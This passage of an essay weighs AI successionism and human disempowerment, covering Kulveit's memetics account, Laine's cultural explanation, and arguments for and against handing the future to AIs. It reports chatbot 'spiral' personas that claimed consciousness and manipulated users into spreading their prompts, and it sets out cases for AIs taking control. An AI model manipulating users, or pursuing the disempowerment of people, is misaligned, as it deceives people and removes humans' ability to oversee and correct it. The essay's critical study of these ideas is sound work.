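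Other quotations Kulveit uses could mislead. He illustrates inevitability with a quotation from Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that the only choice is whether to hasten a technological revolution or wait for others to start it. They were writing about automating work, which they expected to benefit people. He illustrates the worship of power with a line about a violent assault on the unknown, which the investor Marc Andreessen adapted from the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. But in the same passage Andreessen insists that people will always be the masters of technology. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* describes him as expecting AI to bring a golden age of abundance.

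Kulveit presents these passages as raw material for successionism, so his argument doesn't strictly require Andreessen to be a successionist. A better example for his purpose is Guillaume Verdon, founder of effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Verdon argues from physics that the universe favors matter that captures more energy, and that people should speed up this process. He has also written that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life.

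### AI personas as carriers

Chatbots can also spread such ideas. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described "spiral" personas. These were characters that chatbots, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, took on in long conversations with some users. The personas claimed to be conscious, wrote mystical texts full of spirals and encouraged users to post these texts online. Some posts contained prompts that could produce a similar persona in another person's chat. Lopez collected the cases from public forums, so they do not show how common these personas were.

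The personas can spread without wanting to. If a persona convinces a user that it is conscious and needs her protection, she may save its prompts and share them. If it bores her, she closes the chat and doesn't share it, so the convincing personas are copied more. Kulveit observes that they usually promote a partnership between humans and AI. Open calls to replace humanity would presumably put off the users who would otherwise share the prompts.

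AI companies have the opposite incentive, because they want their products to seem harmless, and they often instruct them to deny being conscious. Kulveit placed two Claude models from 2025 between these extremes, because they granted that succession was possible in theory but stressed the protection of people. He expects ideas about AI consciousness and rights to benefit when AI systems repeat them, but says the overall effect is unclear. The spiral personas still relied on people to copy them, so they were not an example of the culture without human hosts that Kulveit fears.

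### Would the account explain any belief about AI?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that one could write much the same essay about AI safety. Belief in AI risk offers comforts too. One reader wondered whether being almost certain of doom was the comfortable position, since more bad news hardly hurts and nobody can blame you for failing to prevent it. Another mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling they know an important secret. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the "doom memeplex" and had notes for an essay on it. He also agreed that he should have used several ideologies as examples.

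Marta may be right about AI's wisdom even if she believes in it because it comforts her. If Kulveit is right about how she came to believe it, agreement from a hundred colleagues under the same pressure is little extra evidence that the belief is true, but their arguments still need an answer.

One commenter thought that most successionists reach their view by reasoning about value and consciousness. Kulveit replied that people hold some beliefs because they are useful rather than comforting, such as the belief that they should stop at red lights. Successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or coordinate with others, so he looks for another reason for its spread. He grants that careful reasoning plays a part but guesses that it is small, because questions of ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any answer. He also says that "close to zero"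 philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses.

The philosopher Derek Shiller defended a related view in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He argued that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives, they should engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to those beings. This does little to weaken Kulveit's claim, since Shiller assumes that people could choose their successors' traits, and companies racing one another might build something quite different. But Shiller wrote five years before ChatGPT was released, and Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988. The pressures on today's AI engineers cannot explain why either man had the idea, though they might explain why more people find it attractive now.

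Another reader doubted that successionists ever feel the fear or sadness that Kulveit describes. On this view, they trust progress so completely that they never seriously consider the downsides, and Marta would have slept well even before she became a successionist. After she became one, an outsider would have trouble telling which explanation was right, so it would help to know how she felt beforehand.

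### What data could check

Kulveit expects the tension to grow as AGI approaches and to be strongest among people socially close to its developers, so successionism should appeal most to them. Researchers could test this by putting the same questions every year to staff at leading AI companies, programmers in other industries and the general public. They would have to ask whether replacement would be welcome as well as how likely it is. They should also survey people before they join an AI company and again a few years later, because those who already like the idea may be more likely to apply.

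So far the evidence is only suggestive. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which AI researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. The wish to be on the right side of history could explain this, but so could ordinary enthusiasm. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not." If that is right, few researchers face Marta's dilemma, although staff at the leading companies may differ from the rest of the field.

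When a reader suggested that the essay applied only to a small minority who work in AI, Kulveit replied that the other tensions affect far more people. Dread is certainly widespread. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of participants in surveys of the US public agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. But 72.4% also called AI safety one of the most important issues in the world today, so many frightened people want more caution. If successionism proves to be concentrated among AI builders, guilt about their work is a more likely cause than dread.

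### San Francisco, procedure and mathematics

In July 2026 the writer Rudolf Laine gave a cultural explanation that builds on Kulveit's. It begins with San Francisco, where people who work on AI walk past homeless addicts and human excrement while spotless driverless cars go by. Laine thinks it is easy to conclude there that humanity is fallen and machines are not.

A second influence is the modern habit of trusting impersonal procedure over personal judgment. Hospital ethics boards and government purchasing rules exist partly because individuals once made bad decisions. Laine fears that a society used to such procedures will eventually let AI decide everything, because people who do what the AI recommends don't have to take responsibility for the result. This would also help explain how officials could approve whatever an AI proposed without believing that AI deserves to rule.

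Laine considers reverence for mathematics the most important reason. A gifted child finds that mathematics makes sense in a way that people don't, wins prizes for it and learns that it gives power over the physical world. As an adult, she may feel that whatever is good must also exist in a purer form, independent of human bodies and habits. Laine admits to being drawn to this idea too. This reverence combines easily with a long Western tradition of moral abstraction, from early Christians who held the material world in low regard to the campaigns that widened the moral circle.

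The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations. If Laine is right, a mathematician in San Francisco who has never worked on AI should be unusually open to successionism, and an AI engineer in a city with a different culture should be less so. If Kulveit is right, the engineer should be the more open of the two, wherever she lives. A survey that recorded people's city, training and job could compare the explanations. An advantage of Laine's is that it doesn't require anyone to feel guilty or afraid, but it is worse at explaining why interest would grow now, since the reverence for mathematics is very old.

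### Defenses and the risk of a propaganda contest

Kulveit hopes that knowing about the process will protect people a little. He advises people to pause before adopting a surprisingly elegant answer to their worries about AI, especially one that makes them the hero. He also suggests learning to tolerate the tension, for instance by going into nature or sitting with the feeling. This advice is useful whatever a person believes about AI, including for someone who enjoys being among the few who see disaster coming.

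He also wants better pro-human ideologies. He thinks those that insist AI can't do much will fail as it improves, and that flat denials that AI could ever deserve moral concern are unsound. His appendix offers "counter-memes", short arguments for keeping humanity that he considers both true and likely to spread.

One reader turned these into slogans, including "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism" and "ChatGPT 8 Wants Little Timmy's Atoms", but then noticed Ngo's comment and felt bad about making ammunition. Ngo had called the essay a new weapon, more sophisticated than calling people who fear AI neurotic, and thought it was bad form to psychoanalyze opponents before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three essays, starting with a neutral account of how ideologies spread that both sides could accept. Kulveit doubted that readers would see the point of the theory without an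 example, and said that explaining how any ideology spreads tends to weaken it.

Other readers wanted slogans to use against successionism. One argued that humanity must win this contest to survive, and that successionism is already discussed on large podcasts. Another expected public anger at AI to be a crude but useful tool. A third replied that catchy phrases can polarize people and that the most reliable protections need no slogan. For example, nobody advertises bread as free of anthrax, because buyers trust the institutions that keep it safe. This reader suspected that competing through slogans might even favor successionism, since AI may be better at producing words and images than at building and maintaining humane institutions.

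## Which kinds of human survival matter?

Some of what people value about humanity could survive while the rest is lost. At least four things might continue: the biological species, human culture, human values, and people's power to direct their own future. Kulveit and colleagues' argument has implications for each, though they offer no theory of survival and do not separate the four.

### Species, culture, values and power

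Humans could be numerous and still have no say in anything, like the well over a billion cattle alive today. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst version of an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence." The paper counts a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people are still alive, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen. This implies that the survival of *Homo sapiens* is not enough to avoid such a catastrophe. It is less clear whether that survival is necessary, since the paper does not address whether descendants of another kind could take our place.

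Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are marginal within modern states even though their artists have modern tools, digital media spread their traditions, and ties between tribes are stronger. They think human culture could likewise flourish and be marginal. They say this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but that people would be less able to steer where culture went. The paper leaves out that Indigenous peoples lost most of their land and that government schools punished their children for speaking their own languages. Much of the later revival depended on tribal governments and legal rights, which suggests that a culture without any power would be less secure.

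Values are harder to trace. Suppose that most people today want to raise their own children, but decades of AI-made stories and advice persuade their descendants to leave the job to machines, and the descendants are satisfied. If culture can capture preferences, as Kulveit argues, their approval would not prove that the earlier values had survived. The ancestors' disapproval would not prove a loss either, since many people's grandparents disapproved of interracial marriage. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, and that many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible, but they argue that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. This works for starvation, but less well for child-rearing, where people disagree about what welfare is.

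*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is mainly about power, and losing some power is not always a catastrophe. The paper sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction, and they have no realistic way to get it back. If a city lets AI run its water supply but voters can still change the system's goals or replace it, the city has only delegated a task. The vote would mean little if nobody could run the pipes without the AI and no institution could train anyone to do so. The paper adds that a long failure to recover does not prove that recovery is impossible.

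Power also helps protect the other three, because people who can still change course can revive a neglected art or reconsider a mistaken belief. But they can also choose to give up all their power.

### Who steers and whose lives count

Laine distinguishes two forms of successionism. *Control successionism* holds that humans should not steer the future. *Experiential successionism* holds that the world's value need not come from human lives, so a universe containing only AIs could be good, and perhaps better than a human one.

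Laine accepts a mild form of AI control. For example, an AI official might be provably incorruptible, which would allow new kinds of government. But Laine objects to the stronger idea that people should not make judgments about the world's future, or even about their own lives. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

A person can hold either view without the other. Someone who wants a wise AI to govern a world of happy people would have humans give up control, but still cares about human lives. Someone who wants human rulers to fill the galaxy with blissful digital minds, and doesn't mind if few humans are left, is closer to experiential successionism.

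### The case for a successor

Daniel Faggella bases his case for a "worthy successor" on consciousness, which he says may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. In his view, humanity carries consciousness forward but may not be the best at doing so. He asks why anyone should stop AI if it could carry consciousness much further and create bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine. Sigal Samuel heard him make this case at the New York symposium and reported it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella thinks it is parochial to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes."

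Common reasons for ranking people above animals give him some support. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers theories on which humans matter more because they have richer pleasures or can reason about their duties. On such theories, a machine with much richer pleasures or much better reasoning might matter more than a human. Someone who justifies eating beef by saying that cows matter less would find this hard to dismiss. But a person could accept it without wanting humans to disappear, just as most people think a child matters more than a dog without wanting a world with no dogs.

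People also mean different things by "successor". The cosmologist Martin Rees thinks people should step aside if AIs are conscious, according to the title of his interview on Faggella's show, The Trajectory (*Martin Rees*). In the show's *Joe Carlsmith* interview, the successor is a wiser civilization that uses AI.

Richard Sutton says that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it, although AIs may "displace us from existence" (quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*). He compares AIs to children, whom parents guide and teach but who "grow into their own beings." The comparison is a good reason not to treat a conscious AI as a mere tool, but children do not normally displace their parents from existence. Even if some succession is inevitable, people may still be able to influence when it happens and what replaces them.

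One of Laine's readers questioned the assumption that distant human descendants are "us". The reader felt no more attached to a human civilization 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs, because neither was more likely than the other to share the reader's present values. Another reader imagined people who come to know a future AI as compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and choose it as their heir instead of having children. This reader asked why someone who expects to make that choice in 50 years, and to make it correctly, should not accept it now. The argument is sound if you know that the later judgment will be correct. But an AI that can win people's love might also be able to mislead them, so their affection alone would not show that they had chosen correctly.

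In an Effective Altruism Forum comment on the paper, Matthew Barnett argued that peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. When industrialization reduced the aristocracy's share of power, individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and many other people gained. Barnett thinks the same could happen with AIs, whose interests and choices may deserve respect. On this view, the important moral distinction is between minds that can feel and minds that cannot, and AIs, like humans, may be able to feel. Barnett also argues that each of us is already far weaker than everyone else combined, yet the law protects us. A critic asked whether chimpanzees could have established a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

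Barnett gives a good reason for people to share power with AIs that can feel. It is a less convincing reason for people to accept having no power, since a duke who lost his privileges could still vote. But even equal votes might leave people with little influence. If ten billion people shared a democracy with ten trillion digital minds, the people would have about 0.1% of the votes.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) welcomes that result. The post argues that AIs could become wiser, kinder and faster at difficult decisions than any human, and that humans in control would probably waste most of what the future could offer. One reason is that small moral disagreements can have enormous consequences. Suppose a trillion people each have a welfare of 1. If total welfare is what matters, their existence adds a trillion units of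 value. If adding a person is good only when her welfare exceeds 5, their existence subtracts four trillion. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world guided by a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best world. An unguided world, which the blogger expects if humans stay in charge, would have less than 10% of the value of that compromise world, by the same guess.

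Bentham's Bulldog would first require strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims, that their preferences were stable but open to good arguments, and that they had already succeeded at smaller tasks such as running a company. People might keep control of nearby space while AIs used the rest to create as much value as possible. To the objection that this would disenfranchise humans, Bentham's Bulldog replies that the alternative could disenfranchise far more digital minds. The estimates are guesses, and they matter most if there are moral truths for AIs to discover. If there are none, the AIs are supposed to apply a compromise among the theories people would reach after ideal reflection, so the standard would still come from human values.

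### Consent, irreversibility and ignorance

In the appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit's most direct reply is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mainly have to rely on force or trickery, and neither would make replacement right. Kulveit adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might live later, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get them here. The appeal to ancestors is the weakest of these points, since people rightly ignore many of their ancestors' wishes. The objection to force and trickery is stronger, but it does not cover a gradual transfer that people agree to at every step.

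For that case, Kulveit warns instead that getting better at persuading people is not the same as making progress in moral philosophy. Some users gave resources and affection to chatbot personas that few people would want running the world, and later systems will be more persuasive. Bentham's Bulldog proposes, as one test, asking professional philosophers whether AIs have become better at philosophy than the best humans. That test could fail because philosophers can also mistake a persuasive argument for a sound one.

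Kulveit's remaining argument is that nobody fully understands consciousness, meaning or value, so replacing humanity could destroy things whose importance people had not yet recognized, with nobody left to restore them. Laine illustrates this with a visitor who offers to replace a forest with greener, livelier plastic plants and drones. When the forest's admirer mentions growth, smells and insects, the visitor promises more of each, but no list captures everything the admirer would miss. A reader replied that real forests can be improved too, and imagined one with giant climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. That seems right, but Kulveit's argument is about irreversible changes, and people who add walkways to a forest can remove them if they dislike them.

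Kulveit allows that a wiser humanity might choose some kind of handover, but thinks people are still far from the limits of their wisdom, individually and together. A considered choice by that wiser humanity would be very different from a handover driven by competition. One reader thought Kulveit conceded too much, because most people would not want their descendants to dwindle to nothing even if human intelligence had reached its limit. Another thought the idea unrealistic, since AI is improving much faster than people are.

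Waiting also has risks. A reader argued that if humanity faces a large risk of destroying itself, it will probably find the means within centuries, with or without AI. A powerful AI could at least preserve itself and might protect people too, whereas without one the solar system could end up with no intelligent life. This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks unaided survival unlikely. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make the more limited argument that humans have absolute intrinsic value and we should preserve them, but that a successor could carry on that value if extinction became imminent. This is a reason to prepare a successor in case of disaster, but not to cause the disaster.

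Samuel rejects the cosmic viewpoint. She writes that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us." On this view, people don't need a cosmic justification for their survival. AIs could still have valuable lives, since a conscious AI would also be someone. Samuel also rejects a humanism that protects a fixed human nature, because people have always changed. Farming altered our jaws, for example, and algorithms are altering our attention. She wants a humanism that helps people decide which changes to embrace and which to refuse.

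Nina Panickssery also bases her argument on attachment. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. But she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family, and would not sterilize her relatives to make room for kinder and smarter strangers. One reader replied that he also had a hardwired urge to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. Being innate is not enough to justify a preference, but wanting one's family to continue holds up far better on reflection than wanting to hurt people.

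Laine similarly says that people may have goals without justifying them in objective terms. A critic pointed out that AI developers could use the same argument to defend building a successor, and the successor could use it to defend taking over. A right to protect one's own future therefore needs limits on what one may do to other people's futures.

### Four illustrative futures

The following futures are illustrations, not forecasts, and the entries are judgments that a reader could dispute.

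| Future | Species | Culture | Values | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable people without influence | Continues | Continues, perhaps at the margins | May continue | Lost |
| Uploads chosen after long reflection | Ends if everyone uploads | Continues | Probably continue | Continues if uploads are people |
| AIs that keep human art but leave no people | Ends | Survives as a collection | Uncertain | Lost |
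| People in charge whose wishes AI culture has shaped | Continues | Changes greatly | Doubtful | Continues in form |

**Comfortable people without influence.** Everyone has a good home, excellent medical care and time for friends, but AIs make every important decision. A control successionist would accept this if the AIs governed well. Barnett could accept it if the change was peaceful and the AIs had good lives too. Bentham's Bulldog could accept it only if the AIs were morally reflective, not merely skilled at making profits. Kulveit and colleagues would call it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell. Sienicki and Sienicki's test would count it as an existential catastrophe only once people had no realistic way to regain influence.

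**Uploads chosen after long reflection.** In this scenario, people spend centuries studying consciousness and debating what they want, then move into computers one family at a time. Kulveit's argument is compatible with this outcome but doesn't commit him to approving of it. Panickssery says it might be fine if the uploads were faithful and lived equally real lives, and if each generation mattered for its own sake. She is unsure about editing herself gene by gene into a remote descendant, but leans towards yes if she could reflect on each step. But even a faithful upload might be only a copy, in which case every original person would have died, though the copies might preserve human culture and values. If people do survive uploading, a reflective majority might still come to regard having an unenhanced child as abuse and forbid it, and the people it overruled would lose power over their own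 lives even if the majority was wise.

**AIs might preserve human art after all the people are gone.** They might restore paintings, perform Bach and study novels. At the symposium's drinks party, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction because AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. An experiential successionist could also accept this outcome if the AIs were conscious and had good lives. If they felt nothing, nobody would experience the art, and much of the usual case for succession would no longer apply. Lavazza and Vilaça could see such AIs as a last resort, while Samuel and Panickssery would object that the people to whom humanity mattered most were gone.

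**People could stay in charge while AI culture shapes what they want.** In this case, elections are honest, people own the companies, and the AIs obey. But AIs have produced nearly all the stories, advice and arguments that people grew up with, and voters now want to spend most of the world's wealth on spreading those ideas. Anyone who judges a society only by whether people get what they currently want would accept this outcome, and it appears to meet the paper's own definition of alignment. Kulveit would not accept it. He expects disempowerment to feel fine to the people living through it, because they will have learned from their culture to see it as moral progress.

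Every culture shapes its members, so influence alone cannot be the objection. More useful tests are whether people could hear the other side, try a different way of life and reverse the decision, and whether the same methods would have persuaded them of almost anything. These tests are inferred from Kulveit's warning about persuasion, and he does not propose them himself. They would count against a culture that hid its failures, but not against one that people had freely examined and still liked.

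### Amy, Bob, Charles and Dorothy

The commenter from Belgium, who doubted that captured preferences were a distinct crisis, used four imaginary owners of distant stars to make a different objection. Amy leaves most of her wealth to an upload of herself, which makes rash changes to its own mind and becomes something she would never have endorsed. Her stars end up no more valuable to humans than if they were full of paperclips. Bob avoids such experiments and settles his planets with biological descendants, who live in something like a richer, sunnier Denmark. Charles does the same, but rearranges his stars and planets to support a hundred times as many happy worlds. Dorothy sets up a wise and varied society of humans, uploads and other minds that uses her resources as efficiently as possible.

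Only Amy suffers the outcome Kulveit fears. But if Amy's outcome is worth 0 and Bob's is worth 1, the commenter values Charles's at 100, so the gap between Bob and Charles is 99 times the gap between Amy and Bob. The commenter considers the gap between Charles and Dorothy even more important. On this view, wasted resources matter much more than disempowerment, and a cautious human future could be almost as disappointing as an alien one.

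The calculation assumes that a hundred happy worlds are a hundred times as good as one. Someone might instead give 1,000 points to the existence of any flourishing human civilization and one more point for each happy world. Bob would then score 1,001 and Charles 1,100, so Amy's loss would be about ten times as important as Bob's waste. Many people who care about humanity's survival probably think more like this, although it means the second through hundredth worlds add surprisingly little value.

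The example also gives each owner a separate share, so Amy's mistake leaves the others free to do better. If everyone lost influence together, nobody could copy Charles's engineering or learn from Dorothy. Bentham's Bulldog would reply that wise AIs are more likely than Bob to find Dorothy's arrangement. But in the commenter's description, her arrangement is good partly because she and her descendants endorse it on reflection.
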